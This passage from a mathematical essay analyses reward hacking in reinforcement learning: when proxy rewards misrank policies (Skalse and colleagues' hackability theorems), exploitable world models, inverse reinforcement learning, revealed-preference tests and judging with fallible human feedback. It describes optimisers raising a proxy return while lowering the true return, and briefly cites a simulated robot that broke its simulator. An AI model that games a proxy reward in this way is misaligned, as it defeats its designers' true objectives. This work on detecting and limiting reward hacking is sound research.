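
### An example with three actions

Suppose there is one state and three actions, and we scale the occupancies to sum to 1, so that they equal the action probabilities. The true rewards are (3, 2, 0) and the proxy rewards are (3, 1, 0). A policy initially chooses each action with equal probability. The probability of action two then falls by 0.1, while the probability of action one rises by 0.04 and that of action three by 0.06.

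| | Action one | Action two | Action three | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal use | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 1.667 |
| After the change | 0.373 | 0.233 | 0.393 | 1.353 | 1.587 |

The proxy return rises by 0.04 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.02, and the true return falls by 0.1 × 2 − 0.04 × 3 = 0.08.

The proxy value of action two is too low relative to actions one and three. Under the true reward, action two is worth as much as a mixture of two thirds action one and one third action three. Under the proxy, it is worth only as much as one third action one and two thirds action three. Replacing action two with a mixture of actions one and three therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return whenever the share of action one is between one third and two thirds, as in the table, where it is 40%.

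The projected rewards give the same result. With one state, projecting a reward means subtracting its average from each entry, which gives (4/3, 1/3, −5/3) for the true reward and (5/3, −1/3, −4/3) for the proxy. These vectors have the same length, so the direction d is proportional to their difference, (1, −2, 1). Taking 0.1 from action two and giving 0.05 to each of the others raises the proxy return by 0.05 and lowers the true return by the same amount.

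The angle between the arrows is about 22 degrees. If all directions are equally likely, about 12% of the small changes that raise the proxy return lower the true return. A non-trivial proxy avoids every such error only if its reward for action two is exactly two thirds of the way from its reward for action three up to its reward for action one, as in (6, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 1).

### Why no one-sided test remains

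For a consumer who satisfies the four premises, the only error the old-weight test can make is to show a gain that didn't happen, and the only error the new-weight test can make is to miss a real one. An economist who knows which error a test can make can still draw a firm conclusion from one of its two results.

No such test exists when the true objective is linear. Policies with equal true return lie on flat, parallel surfaces, and so do policies with equal proxy return. At an interior point, the two surfaces either coincide or cross. If they coincide and both returns rise in the same direction, a rise in the proxy return is necessary and sufficient for an improvement. If they cross, some changes raise the proxy return but lower the true return. Reversing any of these changes lowers the proxy return and raises the true return, so a proxy with one kind of error also has the other. In the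 example, moving from the second row of the table back to the first raises the true return by 0.08 but lowers the proxy return.

Testing with both old and new weights doesn't help either. The consumer faced different prices in the two years, but a designer normally scores both policies with the same reward function, so the two tests are the same.

Prices that matched the consumer's preferences at a chosen bundle protected the consumer from bad weights; curved utility alone would not have. These prices are wrong at other bundles, where the rate of exchange between goods differs, but with convex preferences the direction of the error is known. If the true objective is linear, the rate of exchange is the same everywhere, so weights match it either at every point or at none.

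A vertex, by contrast, can be optimal under many sets of weights. The proxy (3, 1, 0) has the wrong value for action two, but it correctly ranks the policy that always takes action one above every other policy.

### Whether the standard is too strict

The two rewards in the three-action example rank the three deterministic policies in the same order, so they have the same best policy. Suppose an optimiser starts by using the three actions equally and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. It first shifts probability from actions two and three to action one, until the policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0), and then shifts the remaining 0.25 from action two to action one. The true return rises from 1.67 to 2.75 and then to 3, its maximum, so this optimiser never makes a harmful change even though the pair is hackable.

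The cleaning counter in the two-room example also forms a hackable pair with the true reward, but optimising it fully keeps the robot in the hall, with a true return of 2 instead of 3. The definition does not distinguish between these cases. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the general criticism that we can't tell from hackability whether the resulting policy is beneficial or detrimental.

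A weaker standard requires only that the proxy and the true reward have the same optimal policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes which changes to a reward meet this standard. We may choose any new values for the states and then adjust the rewards freely, as long as exactly the same actions remain optimal in each state. In the three-action example, any proxy that gives action one the highest reward meets the standard, including (3, −50, 2).

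This would be enough if training always ended at an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues chose a stricter definition because training often ends elsewhere and its course is hard to predict. They cite a simulated running robot that, after better tuning, began to cartwheel and exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies another problem in policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher expected reward. If a proxy gives a bad output a reward above the current average but below that of the best output, the policy can stall near the bad output. The true return then rises more slowly, even though the proxy correctly gives the best output the highest reward.

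The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds for the set of policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the maximum, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both contain open sets. For instance, moving from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.94, 0, 0.06) in the three-action example raises the proxy return from 2.80 to 2.82 and lowers the true return from 2.90 to 2.82. The definition counts a misranking of any size, but the harm in this example is limited, because every policy within 0.2 of the highest proxy return is also within 0.2 of the highest true return.

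The paper calls its definition "arguably too strict", mainly because of its symmetry. A complicated policy with a high true return and a low proxy return makes a pair hackable, even though an optimiser is unlikely to find it. The paper's example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying, because the agent may find them early in training and the designer may come to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true return.

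They suggest relaxing the definition either by ignoring pairs of policies whose true returns differ by less than some threshold, or by counting how many pairs the proxy misranks. Counting would require assumptions about which policies an optimiser is likely to reach. They stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Experiments support this last point. Karwowski and colleagues drew pairs of reward functions at random in several kinds of small environment and blended each pair to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true return rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments, even though by Theorem 1 any non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward forms a hackable pair with it. Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, built proxies by hand and found that optimising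 them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Both rates depend on how the researchers chose the proxies, so neither is an estimate for rewards in general.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) separates what is possible within a class of policies from what a particular algorithm finds, which also depends on the algorithm's search procedure and budget. It treats a training step as a sign of trouble if the proxy return rises while an independent measure of task performance falls.

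Laidlaw and colleagues call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and compare policies with a base policy instead. Under their definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. It is hackable if optimising it gives a lower true return than the base policy. If the base policy is equal use, the proxy (3, 1, 0) correlates with the true reward and is not hackable, because optimising it raises the true return from 1.67 to 3.

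This looser definition allows positive results. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the proxies its method produces are not hackable in this sense. But the definition depends on the choice of base policy. Marklund and colleagues object that the base policy may already be quite good, so a policy that does worse need not be harmful, and that a single threshold does not distinguish a slightly worse policy from a much worse one.

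Ranking every pair correctly is the right standard for someone who wants a guarantee without knowing how the optimiser will behave, but it is too strict as a test of whether a proxy is likely to do harm. The three-action proxy is hackable, yet optimising it fully gives the best possible true return. So when Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", the second part does not follow from the first.

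### Finite sets of policies

Theorem 1 depends on being able to vary a policy slightly in every direction, which is impossible within a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite problem. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that, for any reward function and any finite set of policies with at least two different occupancy measures, another non-trivial reward exists that is unhackable with the first but not equivalent to it.

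The proof gradually changes the reward into its negative, which ranks the policies in the opposite order. Because the set of policies is finite, there is a first moment when the ranking changes. Some pair of policies must tie at that moment, since their returns change continuously and must be equal before the policies can swap places. The reward at that moment reverses no pair, so it is unhackable with respect to the original, but the tie means the two are not equivalent. In the three-action example, lowering the reward for action two from 2 towards −1 keeps the three deterministic policies in order until the rewards reach (3, 0, 0), where actions two and three tie.

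The change must avoid trivial rewards along the way, and the original proof had a gap here. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the theorem also requires that the occupancy measures not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so any two such rewards are either equivalent or hackable. The same is true of any larger set on a line, because each non-trivial reward either rises or falls along the whole line.

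The gap arose because, with two policies, a trivial reward must satisfy only one condition, which is that the policies' returns are equal. Every path from a non-trivial reward to its negative must then cross the set of trivial rewards. With three policies that are not on a line, a trivial reward must satisfy two conditions, so a path can go around that set. The correction is minor in practice because no three vertices of a feasible set lie on one line.

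Skalse and colleagues give special attention to proxies that only remove distinctions. A reward is a simplification of another if it never reverses a strict ranking, keeps every tie and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. Leaving out some rewards or rounding them can easily fail to produce a simplification, as the household robot example shows. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the table lists the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen in that order.

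| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Result for deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | Unhackable |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Hackable |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | Unhackable |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Hackable |

In the second row, cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms has returns of 0 and 2. In the last row, cleaning the attic and bedroom has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but a lower true return (2.5 against 3). Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rough guide that omissions are harmless if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing left in. They know of no simple rule that covers every case, and recommend checking that the proxy and true returns never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

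The proxy in the first row is unhackable but not a simplification. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen tie under the true reward, but the proxy ranks the attic higher. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1.

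By Theorem 3, a non-trivial simplification exists exactly when k ≤ n − 2. Here n is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the occupancy measures in the set, and k is the number of independent directions among the differences between occupancy measures of policies that tie under the original reward. The projected rewards that keep all the ties form a space of n − k dimensions. The original reward and its multiples take up one dimension, so a reward with a new tie requires at least one more.

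The dimension n must be measured within the flat space. Skalse and colleagues instead count independent vectors from the origin, which gives a number one higher. Taken literally, their formula implies that a set of two policies with different returns has a non-trivial simplification. But the only possible new tie is between those two policies, and it makes the reward trivial.

With three actions and true rewards (3, 2, 0), the three deterministic policies have n = 2 and k = 0, so simplifications exist, such as (3, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 0). If the true rewards are (3, 3, 0), then k = 1 and no simplification exists, because any further tie would give all three policies the same reward.

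The environment also limits which distinctions a reward can remove. Skalse and colleagues examine two states in which each action selects the next state, with equal chances of starting in either and a discount factor of 1/2. Of the 24 strict orderings of the four deterministic policies, rewards can produce only 12. One of these ranks the policies, from worst to best, as always going to the first state, staying put, always going to the second state, and switching every time. A reward of 0 for staying in the first state, 3 for leaving it, 2 for leaving the second and 1 for staying there gives these policies returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5, so the worst two tie. No non-trivial simplification of the ordering makes the middle two tie.

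These results offer limited help in training, because most learning methods adjust action probabilities continuously, even if the final policy is deterministic. Some infinite policy sets without an open subset do allow unhackable pairs. Suppose that a policy must either always take action one or mix actions two and three in any proportion. The proxy (3, 0, 0) is unhackable with the true reward (3, 2, 0). The pair becomes hackable if the set also contains mixtures of actions one and three, because an equal mixture of them has a higher proxy return than action two (1.5 against 0) but a lower true return (1.5 against 2).

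### When the model of the environment is wrong

A planner can also have the right rewards but the wrong occupancies, which in economic terms means correct prices but incorrect quantities. This can happen when it predicts what each policy will do using a world model, which approximates how actions change the state.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this error in the same way as reward hacking. Two transition models, each giving the probability of every next state, are exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another under the first model but a lower return under the second.

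Suppose the two-room robot's rewards of 1 for cleaning the hall and 3 for cleaning the kitchen are right, but the door between the rooms sticks, and each attempt to go through it succeeds with probability 1/3. The robot's model assumes that the door always opens, so it predicts an occupancy of 1 for cleaning the kitchen and a return of 3. Going there therefore looks better than staying in the hall, which has a return of 2. In reality, the robot's attempts to leave the hall have an occupancy of 1.5, which leaves only 0.5 for cleaning the kitchen. The true return is 1.5, so the robot should have stayed in the hall.

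The paper proves a counterpart of Theorem 1 for transition models. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial transition models that rank policies differently are exploitable. The proof of Theorem 1 does not apply here, because return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof uses the fact that return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. At each policy, it compares the directions in which the two returns rise fastest. If these directions differ anywhere in the open set, a small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree throughout the open set, the properties of such ratios imply that the two models rank all policies alike. The argument also covers two reward functions in one environment, so Theorem 1 is a special case.

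Theorem 2 has no such counterpart. The paper gives an example with two states and three policies that every transition model ranks in the same order. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step in any state, another never earns anything, and the third always falls between them. An unexploitable pair of models that rank these policies differently therefore cannot exist. This rules out a general existence theorem, but it does not show that exploitation is unavoidable in finite sets, because nothing in the example is exploitable. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee an unexploitable pair.

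The paper also gives a guarantee that ignores small errors. It calls two models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the difference in return exceeds ε under both. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for every state and action the two models assign at most a fraction δ of the probability differently. The models cannot be ε-exploitable if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

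H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For example, if δ is 0.01 and ε is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. The bound is tight, because for any longer horizon some pair of models within the same distance of each other is ε-exploitable. A simpler and slightly more cautious rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps here. By this rule, planning ten times as far ahead with the same tolerance requires a model with one hundredth of the error.

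## What a choice reveals about the true reward

Economists use a consumer's choices as evidence of a utility they can't observe. Whether a designer can learn the true reward from choices depends on who makes them. Afriat makes a similar point about comparing national incomes. Because "value is an attribute of the chooser", the analyst must say who the chooser is.

### Choices made by a trained policy

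Training selects a policy for its high proxy return, so the policy is evidence about the proxy. It is no more informative about the true reward than a revenue-maximising firm's output is about its customers' welfare.

Suppose a workshop can make any quantities x and y of two goods with x² + y² ≤ 100. It earns the most by making (6, 8) at prices (3, 4) and (8, 6) at prices (4, 3). When prices change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the switch in output raises its value at the new prices from 48 to 50. The same happens when prices change back. Someone with fixed tastes can't gain from both switches, so passing the new-weight test isn't evidence of a welfare gain here. A firm whose technology stays the same always passes the test, because it makes whatever is worth most at current prices. The firm's goal is the value of its output at those prices, whereas a consumer's goal is utility, and prices only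 limit what they can buy.

Rewards play the same role for a trained policy. Suppose the designer of the two-room robot first trains it on the true rewards, then retrains it on the cleaning counter. The robot now stays in the hall instead of going to the kitchen. Its return at the new weights rises from 1 to 2, but its true return falls from 3 to 2. In an unchanged environment, any policy that is optimal for a new proxy passes the new-weight test, whatever the true reward is.

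### Rewards that make a demonstration optimal

Behaviour is better evidence if it comes from someone who pursues the true reward, such as a householder who steers the robot by remote control. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards R that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

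(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The matrices P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The inverse matrix converts rewards into the long-run value of starting in each state. The condition means that the demonstrator would not gain in any state by taking action a once and then returning to the policy.

For a policy that visits every state, there is an equivalent condition on occupancies, which also covers rewards that depend on the action. If x* is the demonstrated occupancy measure, then

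R · (x* − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible x

We only need to check the vertices. Each inequality confines R to one side of a plane through zero, so the rewards consistent with the choice form a cone, meaning that any positive multiple of a consistent reward is also consistent. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, identify this cone as the normal cone of the feasible set at x*.

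Suppose the householder steers the robot to the kitchen and cleans there, and we know that moving earns 0. Let h and k be the unknown rewards for cleaning the hall and the kitchen. The demonstrated policy must do at least as well as staying in the hall, so k ≥ 2h, and at least as well as walking back and forth, so k ≥ 0. The true rewards (1, 3) satisfy both conditions, but so do (1, 100), (−5, 0) and (0, 0). About 32% of all directions for (h, k) are consistent with the demonstration.

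The cone is wide because the demonstrated policy is at a vertex, so the objective can turn through a large angle before another vertex becomes better. If the feasible set is a polygon, this angle is 180 degrees minus the angle at the vertex. A point along an edge is optimal only when the objective is perpendicular to that edge, and an interior point is optimal only for trivial rewards. In the example with one state and three actions, the feasible set is an equilateral triangle, so always taking action one is optimal for a third of all reward directions. An optimal demonstrator who mixed actions one and two would reveal more, because those actions would have to be equally good.

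The zero reward belongs to every such cone because it makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no number of further demonstrations can exclude it. Kim and colleagues exclude it by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, but this still allows an equal reward for every state and action, which is just as uninformative.

Practical methods therefore need a rule for choosing one reward from the cone. Ng and Russell's rule favours rewards under which departing from the demonstrated policy loses the most value. Lazzati and Metelli's *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the centre of the set. Either can produce a reasonable guess, but neither eliminates the other rewards in the cone.

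### Why the feasible set has to change

Each inequality from a demonstration ranks the demonstrated policy at least as high as an alternative. So a demonstration can support a change towards the demonstrated policy, but it can never show that another policy is better.

A second demonstration in the same environment can't show an improvement if both policies are optimal for the same true reward, because they then have the same true return. Similarly, a consumer whose budget set and tastes stay the same can't buy something better the second time. The new-weight test can show an improvement only because the budget set changed between the two years.

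The counterpart for a policy is a change in the feasible set. Suppose the door to the kitchen is locked, and the householder has the robot clean the hall. Someone then unlocks the door, and the householder has the robot clean the kitchen instead. The robot could still have cleaned the hall, so the new policy must be at least as good as the old one under the true reward. We can conclude this without knowing any of the rewards.

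The two policies might still tie in true return. The consumer's test rules out a tie because the old bundle would have left money unspent. For a policy, we can rule one out if the old occupancy measure is an interior point of the new feasible set and the true reward is not trivial there. Some small change to the old policy would then raise the true return, so the old policy can't be optimal. In the example, the occupancy measure for staying in the hall is a vertex of the new feasible set, so a tie remains possible.

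### Afriat's theorem

With purchases from several budgets, an economist can test whether any utility function explains all of them. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents the standard test, Afriat's theorem of 1967, as a method of inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a consumer buys bundles q₁, …, q_N at prices p₁, …, p_N. The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

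1. Some locally non-satiated utility function makes every purchase a best affordable choice.
2. There is no cycle of purchases in which the consumer could have afforded each bundle when buying the one before it, with money left over in at least one case.
3. There are numbers u₁, …, u_N and positive numbers λ₁, …, λ_N such that, for every j and k,

u_j ≤ u_k + λ_k p_k · (q_j − q_k)

We can read u_k as the utility of bundle k, and λ_k as the utility of a little more money when the consumer bought it. If the inequalities have a solution, the function

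U(q) = min over k of [u_k + λ_k p_k · (q − q_k)]

explains the purchases. A bundle that was affordable at the time of purchase k cost no more than q_k, so the kth term is at most u_k, and its utility is therefore no higher than that of q_k. This function is concave. If some non-satiated utility function explains a finite set of purchases, a concave one therefore does too, and Krishnamurthy notes that such data can never show that a consumer's utility isn't concave.

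The new-weight test is a special case. For the consumer who went from (4, 4) at prices (1, 1) to (8, 3) at prices (3, 8), the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 4λ₂. The second implies u₂ > u₁, so every utility function that explains the purchases ranks (8, 3) higher. If the second bundle is instead (9, 2) at prices (2, 9), the second inequality becomes u₁ ≤ u₂ + 8λ₂, and the inequalities have solutions that rank either bundle higher. The contradictory purchases of apples and pears require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 8λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 8λ₂. No positive λs satisfy both.

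Additional budgets can settle comparisons that the new-weight test leaves open. Suppose the consumer buys (4, 4), then (7, 3) at prices (3, 7), then (15, 2) at prices (2, 15). At the last prices, (15, 2) costs 60 and (4, 4) costs 68, so a direct comparison is inconclusive. But (7, 3) costs only 59, so the consumer prefers (15, 2) to (7, 3). At prices (3, 7), (7, 3) costs 42 and (4, 4) costs 40, so the consumer prefers (7, 3) to (4, 4). Therefore, (15, 2) is better than (4, 4).

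Krishnamurthy also gives Forges and Minelli's version of the theorem for curved budget limits, in which the constructed utility need not be concave. That version still assumes that adding to any good uses up more of the budget. Feasible sets of occupancies violate this assumption, because the total occupancy is fixed and each state must satisfy its flow equation.

A linear true reward is harder to fit to several choices than a general utility function. If a consumer with linear utility buys some of both goods, the consumer's weights on them must be proportional to the prices. The prices (1, 1) and (3, 8) aren't proportional to each other, so only zero weights fit both the purchase of (4, 4) at the first prices and the purchase of (8, 3) at the second, although √(xy) fits both. Since fewer linear rewards fit, each additional environment can narrow down the true reward quickly, provided it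 is linear.

### Demonstrations in several environments

Krishnamurthy contrasts the economist's approach with classical inverse reinforcement learning. The economist varies the prices and tests whether any utility function fits, whereas in the latter the observer only watches an optimal demonstrator. Amin and Singh instead let the observer choose the environments.

The method starts by finding the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in one state or switch to the other. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. In each of the other states, the observer then lets the demonstrator choose between staying and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or worst state. By adjusting the odds, the observer finds the gamble that is as good as staying. If the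 best state has a reward of 3 and the worst has 0, a state with a reward of 2 is as good as a two-thirds chance of the best state and a one-third chance of the worst.

The number of environments needed grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The method recovers the reward up to scale and an added constant, unless the true reward is constant.

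Other experiments used 10 × 10 grids where the observer could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. Even with the best method that used a single environment, the largest error in the estimated reward of any square averaged more than 5.

A deterministic demonstrator shows only which action is best in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study demonstrators who maximise the reward plus λ times the entropy of their action probabilities, which is a measure of how random the actions are. Such demonstrators take every action sometimes and better actions more often. Even so, in one environment we can choose any value v(s) for each state and find a reward that explains the policy:

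R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

So with n states, n numbers remain unknown even if we observe the policy perfectly. The terms in v are potential-based shaping with the sign of the potential reversed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions over a finite horizon.

A second environment can resolve the ambiguity because the shaping terms depend on the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that policies from two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the only shaping terms common to both environments are constants.

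In the two-room example, the sticking door is enough of a change to distinguish the true rewards from a shaped version. In the order clean hall, leave hall, clean kitchen, leave kitchen, the true rewards are (1, 0, 3, 0) and the shaped rewards are (0, 0, 1, −3). The two rank all policies alike while the door works. When the door opens on only one attempt in three, staying in the hall is better under the true rewards, but trying to reach the kitchen is better under the shaped rewards, with a return of 0.5 against 0 for staying. An optimal demonstrator who stays in the hall therefore shows that the shaped rewards are wrong.

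Predicting what a demonstrator would do in another environment can require less information than identifying the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such predictions that is weaker than the condition for identifying the reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies a similar idea to games, where a learner presents another player with different environments and tries to learn only the aspects of that player's reward that matter for strategy.

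### Pairwise comparisons

A person can often recognise better behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. If they judge policy y to be at least as good as policy x, the true reward must satisfy R · (y − x) ≥ 0. The rewards that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses the same inequality for pairs of trajectories (individual runs of behaviour).

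Comparisons can provide evidence missing from a trained policy's own behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares trajectories from a policy trained on a proxy reward with trajectories from a reference policy. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the rejected trajectory's reward rather than raise the preferred trajectory's reward.

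In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops by a perfectly rational person also reduce to half-spaces. For example, an emergency stop implies that halting was at least as good as continuing. In their example with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow the set of rewards most, because each one implies many inequalities. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow it most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones. Larian, Lin and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave an ambiguity that another environment would resolve.

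We can also work out which new changes a set of comparisons supports. Let d₁, …, d_m be changes in occupancies that people have judged to be good. We can certify another change d if R · d ≥ 0 for every reward consistent with those judgements. This is possible exactly when

d = c₁d₁ + … + c_m d_m, with every cᵢ ≥ 0

If d is a non-negative combination of the dᵢ (within the flat space that contains the feasible set), its value under any consistent reward is a sum of non-negative terms. If it isn't, Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that some reward gives every dᵢ a non-negative value but gives d a negative one. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses the lemma this way to combine preferences.

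With infinitely many judgements, we must also include the limits of such combinations. If people approve of a series of changes that get closer and closer to d, no reward consistent with those judgements can reject d, even if no exact combination produces it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove a related theorem for people who can't rank every pair of lotteries. Under standard axioms, a set of utility functions represents their preferences. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

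Suppose a judge considers the earlier three actions, with true rewards (3, 2, 0), and says only that actions one and two are each better than action three. The judge thus approves moving probability from action three to action one or to action two. If d₁ and d₂ now stand for the changes in the probabilities of actions one and two, the combinations of these approved changes are exactly those where neither d₁ nor d₂ is negative. We can therefore certify a move from equal use to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but not to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), because the judge hasn't ruled out that action two is much better than action one. The second move raises the true return from 1.67 to 2.4, so this test misses some real improvements, as the consumer's new-weight test does.

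More judgements let us certify more changes as improvements. Each row of the table adds to the judgements in the rows above, and the last column gives the share of all truly improving directions that we can certify.

| Judgements | Condition for certifying a change | Share of improvements |
|---|---|---|
| One and two each beat three | d₁ ≥ 0 and d₂ ≥ 0 | 33% |
| One beats two | d₁ ≥ 0 and d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0 | 67% |
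| Two beats an even mixture of one and three, but loses to a mixture with three quarters of one | d₁ + ½d₂ ≥ 0 and d₁ + ¾d₂ ≥ 0 | 91% |

The move to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) passes once the judge says action one beats action two. The earlier harmful change, which added 0.04 to action one and took 0.1 from action two, fails in every row. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) proves in a similar setting that a conclusion supported by earlier comparisons still holds after more are added, as long as some function still fits them all.

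### Mistaken demonstrators and judges

The main objection is that certification relies on people's judgements, which can be wrong. Suppose a judge correctly says that action one beats action three, but wrongly says that action three beats action two. The rewards (3, 0, 2) fit both statements, so checking them for consistency doesn't reveal the mistake. We would then certify moving probability from action two to action three, which lowers the true return.

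Some mistakes contradict each other. If the judge also says that action two beats action one, the three statements form a cycle, which is consistent only with equal rewards. Every change then counts as certified, but only because every reward consistent with the statements values all policies equally.

Economists measure contradictions in purchases with the critical cost efficiency index, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) discusses as a way to evaluate behaviour without knowing the right answers. The index is the largest share of each budget that we can treat as available without the choices contradicting each other. In the apples and pears example, it is 0.5 because the rejected bundle would have cost half of what the consumer spent each time. But someone who consistently makes the same mistake can score a perfect 1, so the index can't show that a judge is right.

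Kim and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by assuming that each one falls short of the best possible true return by at most a declared amount. They keep only the rewards consistent with all these limits. If the limits are correct, the true reward is always among those kept, even if no demonstrator is optimal.

The test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one of them. Under the reward learned from one demonstrator, truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best return by 0.389 on average. With all 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was only 0.043. With a standard method, which chooses the reward that makes the observed behaviour most likely, the shortfall barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because most demonstrators ignored any given shortcut and the pooled data made ignoring it look right.

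The same allowance for error works for comparisons. Instead of guaranteeing that the true return won't fall, it limits how far the return can fall. In the three-action example, moving from equal use to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) combines the two approved changes with weights of 1/6 and 1/15. If each approved change could lower the true return by up to 0.3 per unit of probability, the move lowers it by at most 0.3 × (1/6 + 1/15) = 0.07.

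This reply depends on knowing how large the errors can be. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. Limits that are too tight can exclude the true reward.

Another reply is to model the errors as random. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a judge prefers policy y to policy x with probability

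1 / (1 + e^(−R · (y − x)))

The judge is then more likely to be wrong when the two rewards are close. If the true rewards of three actions are 3, 2 and 0, the judge would prefer action one to action two about 73% of the time, and action two to action three about 88% of the time. With enough repetitions, we could work out from these frequencies that the rewards differ by 1 and 2. A judge who never erred would reveal only the order, so random errors can make simple comparisons more informative if we know the form of the errors.

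But if the errors are systematic, more data only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. If a judge prefers action three to action two 88% of the time because action three looks impressive, the model would give action three a reward 2 higher than action two. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from standard models of behaviour before the inferred reward becomes wrong. The experiments in *Repairing Reward Functions* generate their judgements from the Bradley–Terry model, so they don't show that the method works with judges who are consistently mistaken.

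## True objectives with diminishing returns

A householder who wants both rooms tolerably clean gets diminishing returns from cleaning each one, so their objective is curved. A curved objective allows the one-sided tests that a linear true reward rules out, provided that the rewards match the objective at the right policy.

Let F(x) be the value of an occupancy measure x. F is concave if, for any occupancy measures x and y and any fraction t between 0 and 1,

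F((1 − t)x + ty) ≥ (1 − t)F(x) + tF(y)

A mixture is then worth at least the same weighted average of the values of its parts. Researchers use the name convex reinforcement learning for maximising such an F, because it is the same as minimising the convex function −F. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) studies policies that visit the states as evenly as possible. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that many other problems have this form, including imitating an expert and maximising reward while keeping another quantity within a limit.

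### Two gradient inequalities

The gradient ∇F(x) lists, for each state and action, how fast F rises per unit of extra occupancy at x. We can use these numbers as rewards. Suppose a change of policy moves the occupancies from x to y. Rearranging the definition of concavity gives

F(y) − F(x) ≤ [F(x + t(y − x)) − F(x)] / t

As t shrinks to zero, the right-hand side becomes the slope of F at x in the direction of y, which is ∇F(x) · (y − x). The same argument with x and y swapped gives a second inequality, and together they are

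∇F(y) · (y − x) ≤ F(y) − F(x) ≤ ∇F(x) · (y − x)

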